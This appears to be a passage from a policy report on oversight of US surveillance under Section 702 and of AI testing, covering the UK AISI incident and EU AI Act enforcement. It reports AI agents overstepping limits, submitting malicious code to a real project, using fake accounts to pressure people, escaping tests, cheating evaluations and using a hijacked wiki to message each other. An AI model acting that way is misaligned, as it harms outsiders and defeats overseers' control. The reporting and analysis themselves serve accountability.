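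The government's claims about compliance are weaker, because they cover only the searches that the FBI recorded and leave out those that bypassed the records. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), an official fact sheet dated two days after the secret ruling, reported that 98.9 per cent of the FBI's searches about Americans followed the rules. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* quotes the FBI's director, Kash Patel, as telling Congress that the rate was over 99 per cent "per the FISA Court itself". IBTimes UK reports that none of seven fact sheets from that month mentioned the court's objections.

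The value of Section 702 also doesn't settle whether agents should need a warrant to search its data for an American, as most reformers want. The FBI uses about 20 new search terms for Americans a day, so judges could plausibly handle the requests. Around 3,900 of the terms in 2025 concerned targets or subjects of an FBI investigation, and the bureau might already have enough evidence on many of them to persuade a judge. Another 786 were mainly meant to protect the person, who could be asked for consent or covered by an exception. The remaining 2,700 or so are harder, because agents at an early stage often don't have probable cause and are searching to find out whether there is anything to investigate.

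Board staff worry that paperwork and fear of punishment already deter agents from searches they ought to make. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, suggests that some privacy limits may be overkill, such as those on sharing Americans' names when the NSA vets foreign travellers. If paperwork is part of the reason for the fall in searches, though, the fall may not last, because language models are good at drafting written justifications.

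In a decision unsealed in January 2025, federal judge LaShann DeArcy Hall accepted the reformers' main argument. She held that warrantless searches for the messages of Agron Hasbajrami, a US resident convicted in a terrorism case, had violated the Fourth Amendment, as Common Dreams' *Boosting Reform Calls, Judge Finds FISA Section 702 Backdoor Searches Unconstitutional* reports. Her ruling didn't bind the surveillance court, which has approved the programme twice since.

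### The court, the board and the inspectors general

The surveillance court has real power over Section 702. In February 2025 it rejected a plan to use the programme against drug trafficking, then approved it in April after the NSA and CIA wrote stricter protections for Americans into their procedures. Since 2024 it has had to hear from an independent lawyer in each yearly review. But it learns of violations mainly from the Justice Department, which took ten years to notice that the participants filter was a problem. People whose messages agents have searched almost never find out, so they can't complain to the court. The court has no role in data purchases or Flock searches.

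The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could look more widely, but it has had only one member since early 2025. President Trump removed two Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, just as the chair's term was ending. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that the removals were unlawful. On 1 July, three D.C. Circuit judges suspended that ruling in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). Two of them, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, later formed the majority in a ruling against Anthropic.

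With fewer than three members, the board can't open or close projects, The Record explains. Its staff could publish their Section 702 findings in April 2026 only because a full board had approved the project in December 2024. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes the doubts this raised. The staff did publish awkward facts, including the rise in sensitive searches. But they assessed the procedures that the court had approved in 2025, so the favourable review Congress received didn't cover a critical ruling issued two weeks earlier. While it has fewer than three members, the board also can't start an inquiry into how agencies use AI.

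Inspectors general can demand records and publish findings, but they can't order an agency to stop. The Justice Department's inspector general found in October 2025 that the FBI's widespread violations seemed to have ended, but would not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past", according to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025). The inspector general also found the FBI's internal audit office understaffed, with seven auditors to review every search for an American. At Homeland Security, the administration cut most of the civil rights office in March 2025, as ICE was expanding its use of AI.

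The same automated analysis could help the overseers. A model could read every entry in Flock's search logs and flag officers who gave no real reason for a search or repeatedly looked up the same car. But the overseers would need access to the logs, and there were no logs of the FBI's filter searches.

### How Congress let Section 702 lapse

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. A group of lawmakers from both parties refused to renew it unless the FBI had to get a warrant to read Americans' messages. On 17 April they forced the leadership to accept a ten-day extension. Guariglia (2026), writing for a digital rights group in *Keep Pushing*, celebrated the extension as more time to fight.

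On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew the programme until April 2029. Its bill added monthly reviews of the FBI's searches and criminal penalties for knowing violations, but no warrant requirement, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The next day Wyden offered the Senate a short extension in return for publishing the court's March ruling. Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, objected, as Demand Progress' *Wyden to Force Declassification of Secret Court Opinion on FISA "Serious Abuses"* (2026) recounts.

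Congress agreed to another brief extension, to 12 June. On 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the House bill, and on 11 June the House rejected a further extension by 198 to 218. Democrats refused to support it while Bill Pulte, a housing official, was acting director of national intelligence. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Section 702 lapsed at the end of the next day, but that collection would continue.

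Collection under Section 702 continued after the lapse because the law keeps existing court orders in force until they expire, and the March order runs until 17 March 2027. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had said that the country couldn't go without the programme for six months, according to the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026). But Jay Clayton, Pulte's successor, testified in the autumn that the number of messages collected had not dropped substantially because of the lapse. He worried that companies might stop cooperating, although the Congressional Research Service notes that the court can still order them to comply and hold them in contempt if they refuse.

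After March 2027, agencies would generally need an individual court order for each target, which is hardly possible for about 350,000 people. In June Cotton and another Republican chairman, Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to draft an executive order "if necessary" to fill the gap. President George W. Bush used a secret presidential authorisation for a similar purpose after the attacks of September 2001, and Congress later created Section 702 partly to bring that kind of surveillance under a statute. If Congress lets the programme end, the surveillance could continue with fewer checks.

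As of late November, Congress had not renewed Section 702. Trump has said he will oppose a renewal that doesn't come with his elections bill. Warner and Jim Himes, who is due to chair the House Intelligence Committee in January, want to renew it before the new Congress meets. Himes expects the new Congress to pass "a very different 702". Privacy advocates accuse both men of ignoring the midterm voters, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Warner thinks a renewal can pass only as part of a larger bill, which would probably spare members a separate vote on a warrant requirement.

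### Bills on purchased data

In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate never voted on it. Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* describes a newer bill from Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, that would require probable cause before federal law enforcement could obtain Americans' private digital data. The bill has been in committee since April 2026. Montana passed a law in 2025 that restricts data purchases by its own agencies, but states cannot restrict purchases by federal agencies.

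Agencies object that anyone can buy this data, including foreign governments, so a ban would handicap only American agencies. That is a good argument for regulating the brokers as well, but it is less persuasive as a defence of the purchases, because a foreign government that buys an American's location history can't use it to arrest or deport her.

In November more than two dozen groups asked Congress to end the purchases and require warrants for Section 702 searches. In their letter, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, they argued that this is more urgent because AI makes it "cheaper and easier than ever" to compile and analyse Americans' data. But their proposals mainly concern how agencies obtain or access the data, so an agency that already held a large collection lawfully could still use AI to analyse all of it. Senator Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act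 might prevent that, though only at the Pentagon, which includes the NSA but not the FBI or ICE.

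## When the government's tester causes the incident: the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026

Few of the judges, inspectors and legislators who oversee state surveillance could test an AI model themselves. Britain and the United States each announced a public body to do this in November 2023, and both bodies now test many of the most capable models before companies release them. While the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing a model in July 2026, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. AISI says no harm resulted.

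### Why governments test models themselves

When the UK government founded the institute, it argued that it needed to understand AI better to write effective rules for it. In a first-year review published by AISI (2024), the institute's chair recalled that the responsible department had one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. Eleven months later, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. AISI also argues that a state tester can draw on national security expertise, which private evaluators mostly lack.

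| | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department |
| Earlier name | AI Safety Institute, until February 2025 | US AI Safety Institute, until June 2025 |
| Money | About £66 million a year in 2025 | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 |
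| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Power to stop a release | None | None of its own |

The two bodies agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access and staff. By December 2024 they had together tested one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model before release. In July 2026, according to AISI's list of its publications, they assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

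Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains that AISI, unlike a regulator, doesn't approve or ban models. Its US counterpart, CAISI, doesn't either, but Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary behind June's export ban on two Anthropic models, oversees it. A company would have to consider that before turning CAISI away. British ministers have no similar power over a model developed in California.

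### Who chose the conditions

In the July test, AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. Seven models made 122 attempts. AISI switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, which the developers let it do as a trusted tester, and gave the agents access to the open internet. The developers therefore had some responsibility for the set-up, but AISI made the decision on internet access.

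AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, presents both conditions as standard practice for finding out the most a model can do. It doesn't name an official who approved them. AISI concedes that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

AISI had recent reasons to revisit it. On 21 July it published a finding that models had cheated in all its cyber evaluations, and on the same day OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The unsanctioned actions in AISI's test began four days later.

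AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't thought that models with alignment training needed such instructions. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. This can't be the whole explanation, since agents also misbehaved in runs with the right instructions.

### Who noticed, and who heard about it

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers from one of its testing systems. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. The activity had started on 25 July, but AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran. It eventually counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

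AISI did not stop the attack on the software project. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, did most of the work of stopping it, according to a Reuters interview republished by Carrier Management (2026). He spotted the malicious code while looking for projects to improve his CV, and posted a warning on the project's page. The agent used two accounts to tell him he was mistaken. Demir began to doubt himself, but he checked with Anthropic's own Claude chatbot and stood by his warning. The project's maintainer then rejected the code. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between success and failure was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

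Demir thought he had been arguing with a human hacker until AISI contacted him. AISI says that before its announcement it told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to notify the users the model had dealt with, but it doesn't give the dates. The public heard on 4 August, a week after the discovery. No British law set a deadline, and the American state laws on incident reporting apply to developers, so they would not cover a tester. When Reuters asked for more, AISI referred it to the published report and declined further comment. Reuters could not reach the maintainer.

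### Who investigated

AISI brought in the government's cyber coordination centre, the National Cyber Security Centre, GitHub, both developers and CAISI, according to its technical report, quoted in Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). It also searched its older tests for similar behaviour. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the search had covered around 40,000 transcripts by August.

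On 23 October the institute and Anthropic published separate studies of the model's conduct. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) summarises a longer technical paper by six of the institute's researchers. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation. They added to Mythos 5's notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then restarted the model from just before the attack. It still attacked in every run, although when asked directly it mostly answered that an attack would harm a real person. A section telling it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. A clear instruction in July might therefore have prevented the incident, but AISI could not have relied on it.

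Anthropic's replays produced similar results. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of them, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

Both studies examine why the model attacked, not who let the test run as it did, though Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. AISI's own August report is fairly frank about its mistakes, but it is not independent. The independent part of the inquiry is METR's review, which AISI requested in August. In October, AISI was still giving METR the transcripts and access it needed. METR also has staff inside Anthropic, so it works closely with one of the parties whose conduct it would be reviewing.

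### What changed

AISI now expects staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. It is adding checks that each task has a legitimate solution, and monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. On 1 October it published an update on these changes and the work still to do.

Anthropic also changed its testing practices. After its own models broke into outside systems during tests run by a contractor, it paused outside cyber testing of unreleased models for several weeks. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that it will now require outside testers to follow practices including continuous monitoring and sealed environments without internet access. These rules are sensible, and AISI's test in July would have broken at least two of them. But if they also apply to AISI, a company will be setting the conditions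 under which a government examines its products, and it could use this to narrow a test.

### Who could hold the institute to account

AISI is part of a government department, so the technology secretary answers for it to Parliament. A minister could order an outside inquiry, and a committee of MPs could question the director. Neither AISI's reports nor the press coverage mentions either step. Parliament was in its summer recess when AISI announced the incident. In September AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, but ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes the letter as being about which models the institute was allowed to test.

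The courts are unlikely to hold AISI to account. People can sue a British government department for negligence, but they generally have to show that they suffered damage, and nobody seems to have. Demir lost some time, and the maintainer rejected the code. A claimant in Texas would also have to overcome the immunity that American courts give foreign governments. Hacking offences generally require that the person knew the access was unauthorised, and AISI's staff didn't know what the agents were doing.

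GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service, and it suspended the fake accounts. The suspension is the closest thing to a penalty in the published reports, and it didn't affect the institute. Members of the public can use the Freedom of Information Act to ask the department who approved the conditions, which they couldn't do with OpenAI or Anthropic. The department could refuse on national security grounds.

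AISI has therefore provided much of the information that accountability requires, and more than most companies have disclosed about their own incidents. But it also set the standard, judged its own conduct against that standard and decided what would happen as a result.

### Testing companies that can say no

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and it then publishes findings that may embarrass the developer. On 1 September, four weeks after AISI's report on Mythos 5, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

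The evidence suggests that this was part of a wider restriction rather than a punishment. De Zoete told Byrne that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Later that month *Politico* reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the British until American officials had tested them. An American official told *Politico* that this was the policy for every new frontier model. If so, AISI needs the US government's consent as well as the developer's.

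By October AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he was confident this would continue, but added that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement is (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

The institute kept publishing findings while its access was in doubt. On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October Järviniemi and colleagues reported that Mythos 5 had tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60 per cent of simulated runs, the worst result of the eight models compared. Newer Anthropic models hardly ever did so, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested,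 and the researchers would not confidently attribute the change to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as an open disagreement with Anthropic over whether improved training was the reason.

Dependence is more likely to affect what AISI leaves out. A profile in Raconteur counted 22 models that the institute had tested and reported on without naming them, and two with a detailed public evaluation. Anonymity makes companies more willing to cooperate, but customers can't tell which model did badly. The October paper had similar limits. The researchers suspected that training had pushed Mythos 5 to put finishing a task ahead of everything else, but they couldn't check because they had no information about how Anthropic trained it.

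The department that houses AISI has reasons to stay on good terms with developers. In 2025 the British government signed non-binding agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on using their AI in public services and encouraging investment. An official who wanted one of these companies to open a larger office in London might not welcome a harsh report about its latest model.

### How the American body changed with the president

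CAISI also depends on voluntary access, but a new administration can change its purpose more abruptly. It was set up in response to an executive order by President Biden, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. Its first director left within weeks. In June 2025 Lutnick dropped "safety" from its name, complained that national security had served as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and added resisting foreign rules that burden American companies to its duties. The British institute was disrupted much less when the governing party changed in 2024, although it too dropped "safety" from its name.

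CAISI kept testing models, and its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI survived. But because the secretary can redirect CAISI with a press release, it is poorly placed to publish something the secretary dislikes. The June executive order also left the NSA, not CAISI, to decide which models count as dangerous.

If a CAISI test went wrong as AISI's did, it isn't clear who would investigate. The obvious candidate would have been the Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined major hacking incidents, but the administration cut it in January 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). At the time, the board was investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies.

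### The case for a statute

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, promised a law that would make the companies' testing agreements binding and make the institute more independent of ministers. In October 2026 the institute was still working under voluntary agreements.

A statute could give the institute a right to test models, protect it from political interference, and impose duties on it. Most of the debate concerns the right to test, which is probably the hardest of the three to make work. Parliament could ban companies from selling untested models in Britain, but Mythos 5.1 went only to approved partners, and a company could more easily delay its British launch than defy the White House. The American government could also use export controls to forbid what a British law required.

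Working informally has also helped the institute start quickly and gain access. It had agreements and a research team before a bill could have passed, and developers have let it switch off safeguards and read models' unedited reasoning. For the October study, Anthropic agreed to let a few researchers on each side read complete transcripts. A company facing a legal demand would have its lawyers work out the least it could hand over. Legal powers therefore risk reducing voluntary cooperation, though bank supervisors have managed to combine the two.

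Protection from interference is a stronger reason to legislate, particularly in the United States, but a statute doesn't guarantee that protection. Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board by law, yet Trump left it with a single member.

Parliament could impose duties on AISI without any company's cooperation or any foreign government's permission. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch sits inside Britain's Department for Transport, yet the law protects the independence of its investigations and gives it power to collect evidence. Parliament could give a similar body the job of investigating serious incidents in AI testing, whether the tester is a company, a contractor or AISI. It could also require AISI to report such incidents within a fixed time and to record which official approved internet access for each test.

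## The European Union as supervisor of American companies

The European Union can demand access to American models by law, whereas the British institute can test them only while the developer and the White House allow it. Although no European company makes a model that rivals the best American ones, the EU has leverage because of its market of about 450 million people. Any company that sells an AI model there, wherever it has its headquarters, must follow the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. A developer could leave the market and lose its European customers. If it stays, it will probably not want to train a separate model for Europe, so a rule made in Brussels can also change the model that Americans use.

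### What the AI Act requires

The strictest rules for model developers concern general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Unlike California, the EU sets no minimum revenue. Article 55 gives developers four duties:

- Evaluation: they must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.
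- Mitigation: they must assess and reduce large-scale risks, whether these come from developing the model, selling it or using it.
- Incident reporting: they must tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, about serious incidents "without undue delay".
- Security: they must protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

The duties took effect in August 2025. A voluntary code of practice adds detail, such as a five-day deadline for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. Tech Policy Press reports that the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, but not Meta.

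The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can send developers binding requests for information and fine them for incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission can then tell a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in Europe. It can also interview employees and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, Fortune (2026) reported. A company can appeal a fine to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

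### Eleven days of revenue

The largest fine for a model developer is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR. The percentage applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. At its third-quarter rate of $17 billion, Anthropic would take in $68 billion in a year, and 3 per cent of that is just over $2 billion. The Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, so a fine in 2027 would depend on Anthropic's 2026 revenue, which will be lower than $68 billion because the company was much smaller in January.

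A fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover equals about 11 days of revenue. California's maximum penalty for one violation equals less than eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. But the Commission seldom imposes fines near the maximum. In April 2025 it fined Meta €200 million under a competition law that allowed up to 10 per cent of turnover, which was less than 2 per cent of the maximum. Anthropic has enough cash to pay even the full $2 billion, and losing the European market would hurt it more.

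### What OpenAI reported, and what it did not

On 31 July, European officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their models' break-ins before announcing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring and wrote about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. Fortune reported in September that no American law required OpenAI to disclose this. OpenAI did send the Commission a report, but a spokesman would not say when it had arrived (Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*). Without the date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met the duty to report without undue delay. It is also unclear whether the duty applied. The code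 sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* argues that a wiki full of agents' posts fits neither category cleanly.

OpenAI did not send the report the Act required for at least one incident. In May its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not report this, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

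Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November that her officials had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture. The officials had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The threat of a large fine gives companies a reason to monitor their agents more closely, but companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

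### Whether the Act covers a model nobody sells

OpenAI says that an internal research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, and it never put that model on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act begin only when a developer puts a model on the market. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before that point. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to these activities. He thinks it's a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service because the agent escaped from a test.

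The Commission disagrees, but it has described its position inconsistently. It told Soares that the duties last "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both the official's view and Scannell's.

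Several passages of the Act help the Commission. Article 55 mentions risks that come from developing a model. The research exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents did reach the real world, but the Act defines such testing as deliberate, and OpenAI didn't intend the escape. A recital, an explanatory passage that guides courts but doesn't bind them, says the model duties don't apply to purely internal use that leaves people's rights unaffected. This implies that they might apply when internal use harms outsiders.

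The Commission may not have to win this argument, because OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack. A case about how OpenAI assessed that model's risks would avoid the question of the unreleased one. But it would have to rest on a smaller part of the attack, and it would not help the next time a company loses control of a model it does not sell.

The timing also makes a fine difficult, because the Commission's power to fine model developers began on 2 August, after the attack, and EU law generally forbids penalties that didn't exist at the time of the conduct. It would be easier to punish a continuing failure, such as a report still missing after that date or a risk assessment that a company never revised. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, the Commission wants to know how both companies have changed their risk assessments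 since the incidents.

Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, told Soares that Brussels has the legal powers it needs. But he and three other members have warned of "legislative gaps" in the research phase, since the EU shelved a separate plan that would have made it easier to sue AI companies for harm. Revised rules on defective products, which cover software, apply from 9 December 2026. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, says manufacturers can argue under those rules that a product left their control against their will. Courts would have to decide whether that defence is enough, or whether to look also at what the company did to prevent the escape.

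### From questions to a formal investigation

The AI Office sent its first binding requests in late August. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and it asked more than 30 companies about their training data. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing Euronews, that the AI Office judged them insufficient. On 6 November it sent both companies more specific questions, including how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe. Their replies arrived on 24 November.

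On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same position on 6 December. The Commission had not found that either company broke the law.

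An investigation of this kind needs technical staff. Before the enforcement powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The Commission has since been adding 38 people, but Benifei and Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, both think the office needs far more.

The EU also needs access to the models. After the American export controls of June, it waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again (The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). The EU's cybersecurity agency has since begun testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos the agency received (The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). If Washington forbade an export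 that Brussels demanded, the developer would have to break one government's law to obey the other's, and the Commission could hardly impose a large fine on a company for obeying an American order.

### Soldiers, spies and European governments

The AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. If Anthropic sells a model to both European businesses and the Pentagon, the Act covers it as a commercial product, but it probably doesn't cover Claude Gov, the version for American national security agencies. The Commission can therefore ask Anthropic how it tests Claude, but it can't ask the Pentagon how it uses Claude or the NSA what it has done with the cryptography findings.

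European governments benefit from the same exclusion. A European Parliament inquiry reported in 2023 on the use of the spyware Pegasus against opposition politicians in Poland and journalists in Hungary. Governments had defended such surveillance on grounds of national security. If one of them used AI to analyse what its spyware collected, it could make the same claim to exempt that use from the AI Act.

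The EU has also put pressure on American intelligence agencies through its rules on data transfers. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, challenged the agreement that let companies send Europeans' data to the United States. In 2020 the Court of Justice struck it down, partly because Section 702 gave Europeans too little protection and no adequate way to complain. American companies needed a replacement agreement, so in 2022 President Biden ordered limits on surveillance and set up a body to review Europeans' complaints. The EU had no authority over the NSA, but it could make the agency's conduct expensive for American business. The remedy is fragile because it depends on an executive order and partly on the depleted Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

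The EU also delayed the AI Act's main requirements for "high-risk" systems in a 2026 package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, but left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule. High-risk systems include many that police forces, border agencies and welfare offices use to make decisions about people. European governments thus got extra time to prepare for rules on their own conduct, while the mostly American developers of the largest models did not.

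### Pressure from Washington

President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. His administration has used tariffs to seek looser enforcement, according to Semafor's *EU opens antitrust investigation into Meta over AI use* (2025). In December 2025, after reports that the EU was about to fine X, Elon Musk's social network, Vice President JD Vance said the EU shouldn't be "attacking American companies". The Commission fined X €120 million anyway. Later that month, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law behind the fine, from entering the United States.

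Tariffs give Washington far more leverage than the AI Act gives Brussels. The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so each additional percentage point of tariff on the same volume of trade would cost more than €5 billion a year. That is over twice the largest fine that Anthropic could face. Carmakers and farmers, who have nothing to do with AI, would bear much of the cost.

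The effect of this pressure is unclear. The EU dropped its plan for AI liability and delayed the high-risk rules, but dozens of European companies, including Mistral, had also asked for a delay. The model rules took effect on time, and the AI Office used them within a month. A formal investigation of two leading American companies would be a harder test, and fining either of them would be harder still.

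### Whether a foreign regulator is accountable

National governments nominate the members of the Commission, and the European Parliament approves them and can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. Americans have no say in this, although a European order to restrict a model could lead its developer to change or delay it for everybody. The Commission may also be tempted to protect Mistral, and it has less reason than an American regulator to worry about the United States losing its lead. Undemocratic governments could use the same method. China, for example, could make access to its market conditional on changes that suited its government.

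Europeans have a similar complaint about American companies. They had no vote on OpenAI's tests, yet the attack on Hugging Face affected customers in the EU, according to the Euronews report. A government can reasonably set conditions for companies that choose to sell to its citizens if it publishes the rules and lets companies challenge its decisions in an independent court. The Commission has to do both. The objection is also weaker for some powers than for others. A duty to report incidents to Brussels places almost no burden on Americans and may help them, while an order that changes a model worldwide would impose Europe's judgement on people who never accepted it.

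Supporters of foreign supervision can also argue that it is harder for an industry to capture several supervisors, making them serve its interests, than to capture one. Volkswagen, for example, installed software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. European authorities had seen signs for years that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in tests, but they were close to their own car industry and did little. American regulators, led by the Environmental Protection Agency and California's Air Resources Board, exposed the deception in 2015. Germans also breathed cleaner air as a result, though they hadn't elected those regulators.

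Something similar could happen with AI if the American government became too friendly with its leading companies, or too dependent on them. The benefit of having several supervisors depends on how independent they are. If California, the EU and a federal agency each miss half of all serious incidents, and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss the same incident only one time in eight. But if they rely on the same company report, they will all miss whatever the company misses. The AI Office can partly avoid this by evaluating models itself, as the American regulators did when they tested Volkswagen's cars. The White House can also put pressure on several supervisors at once, by using tariffs against Brussels, withholding new models from London and directing its own agencies. It has less control over elected state attorneys general.
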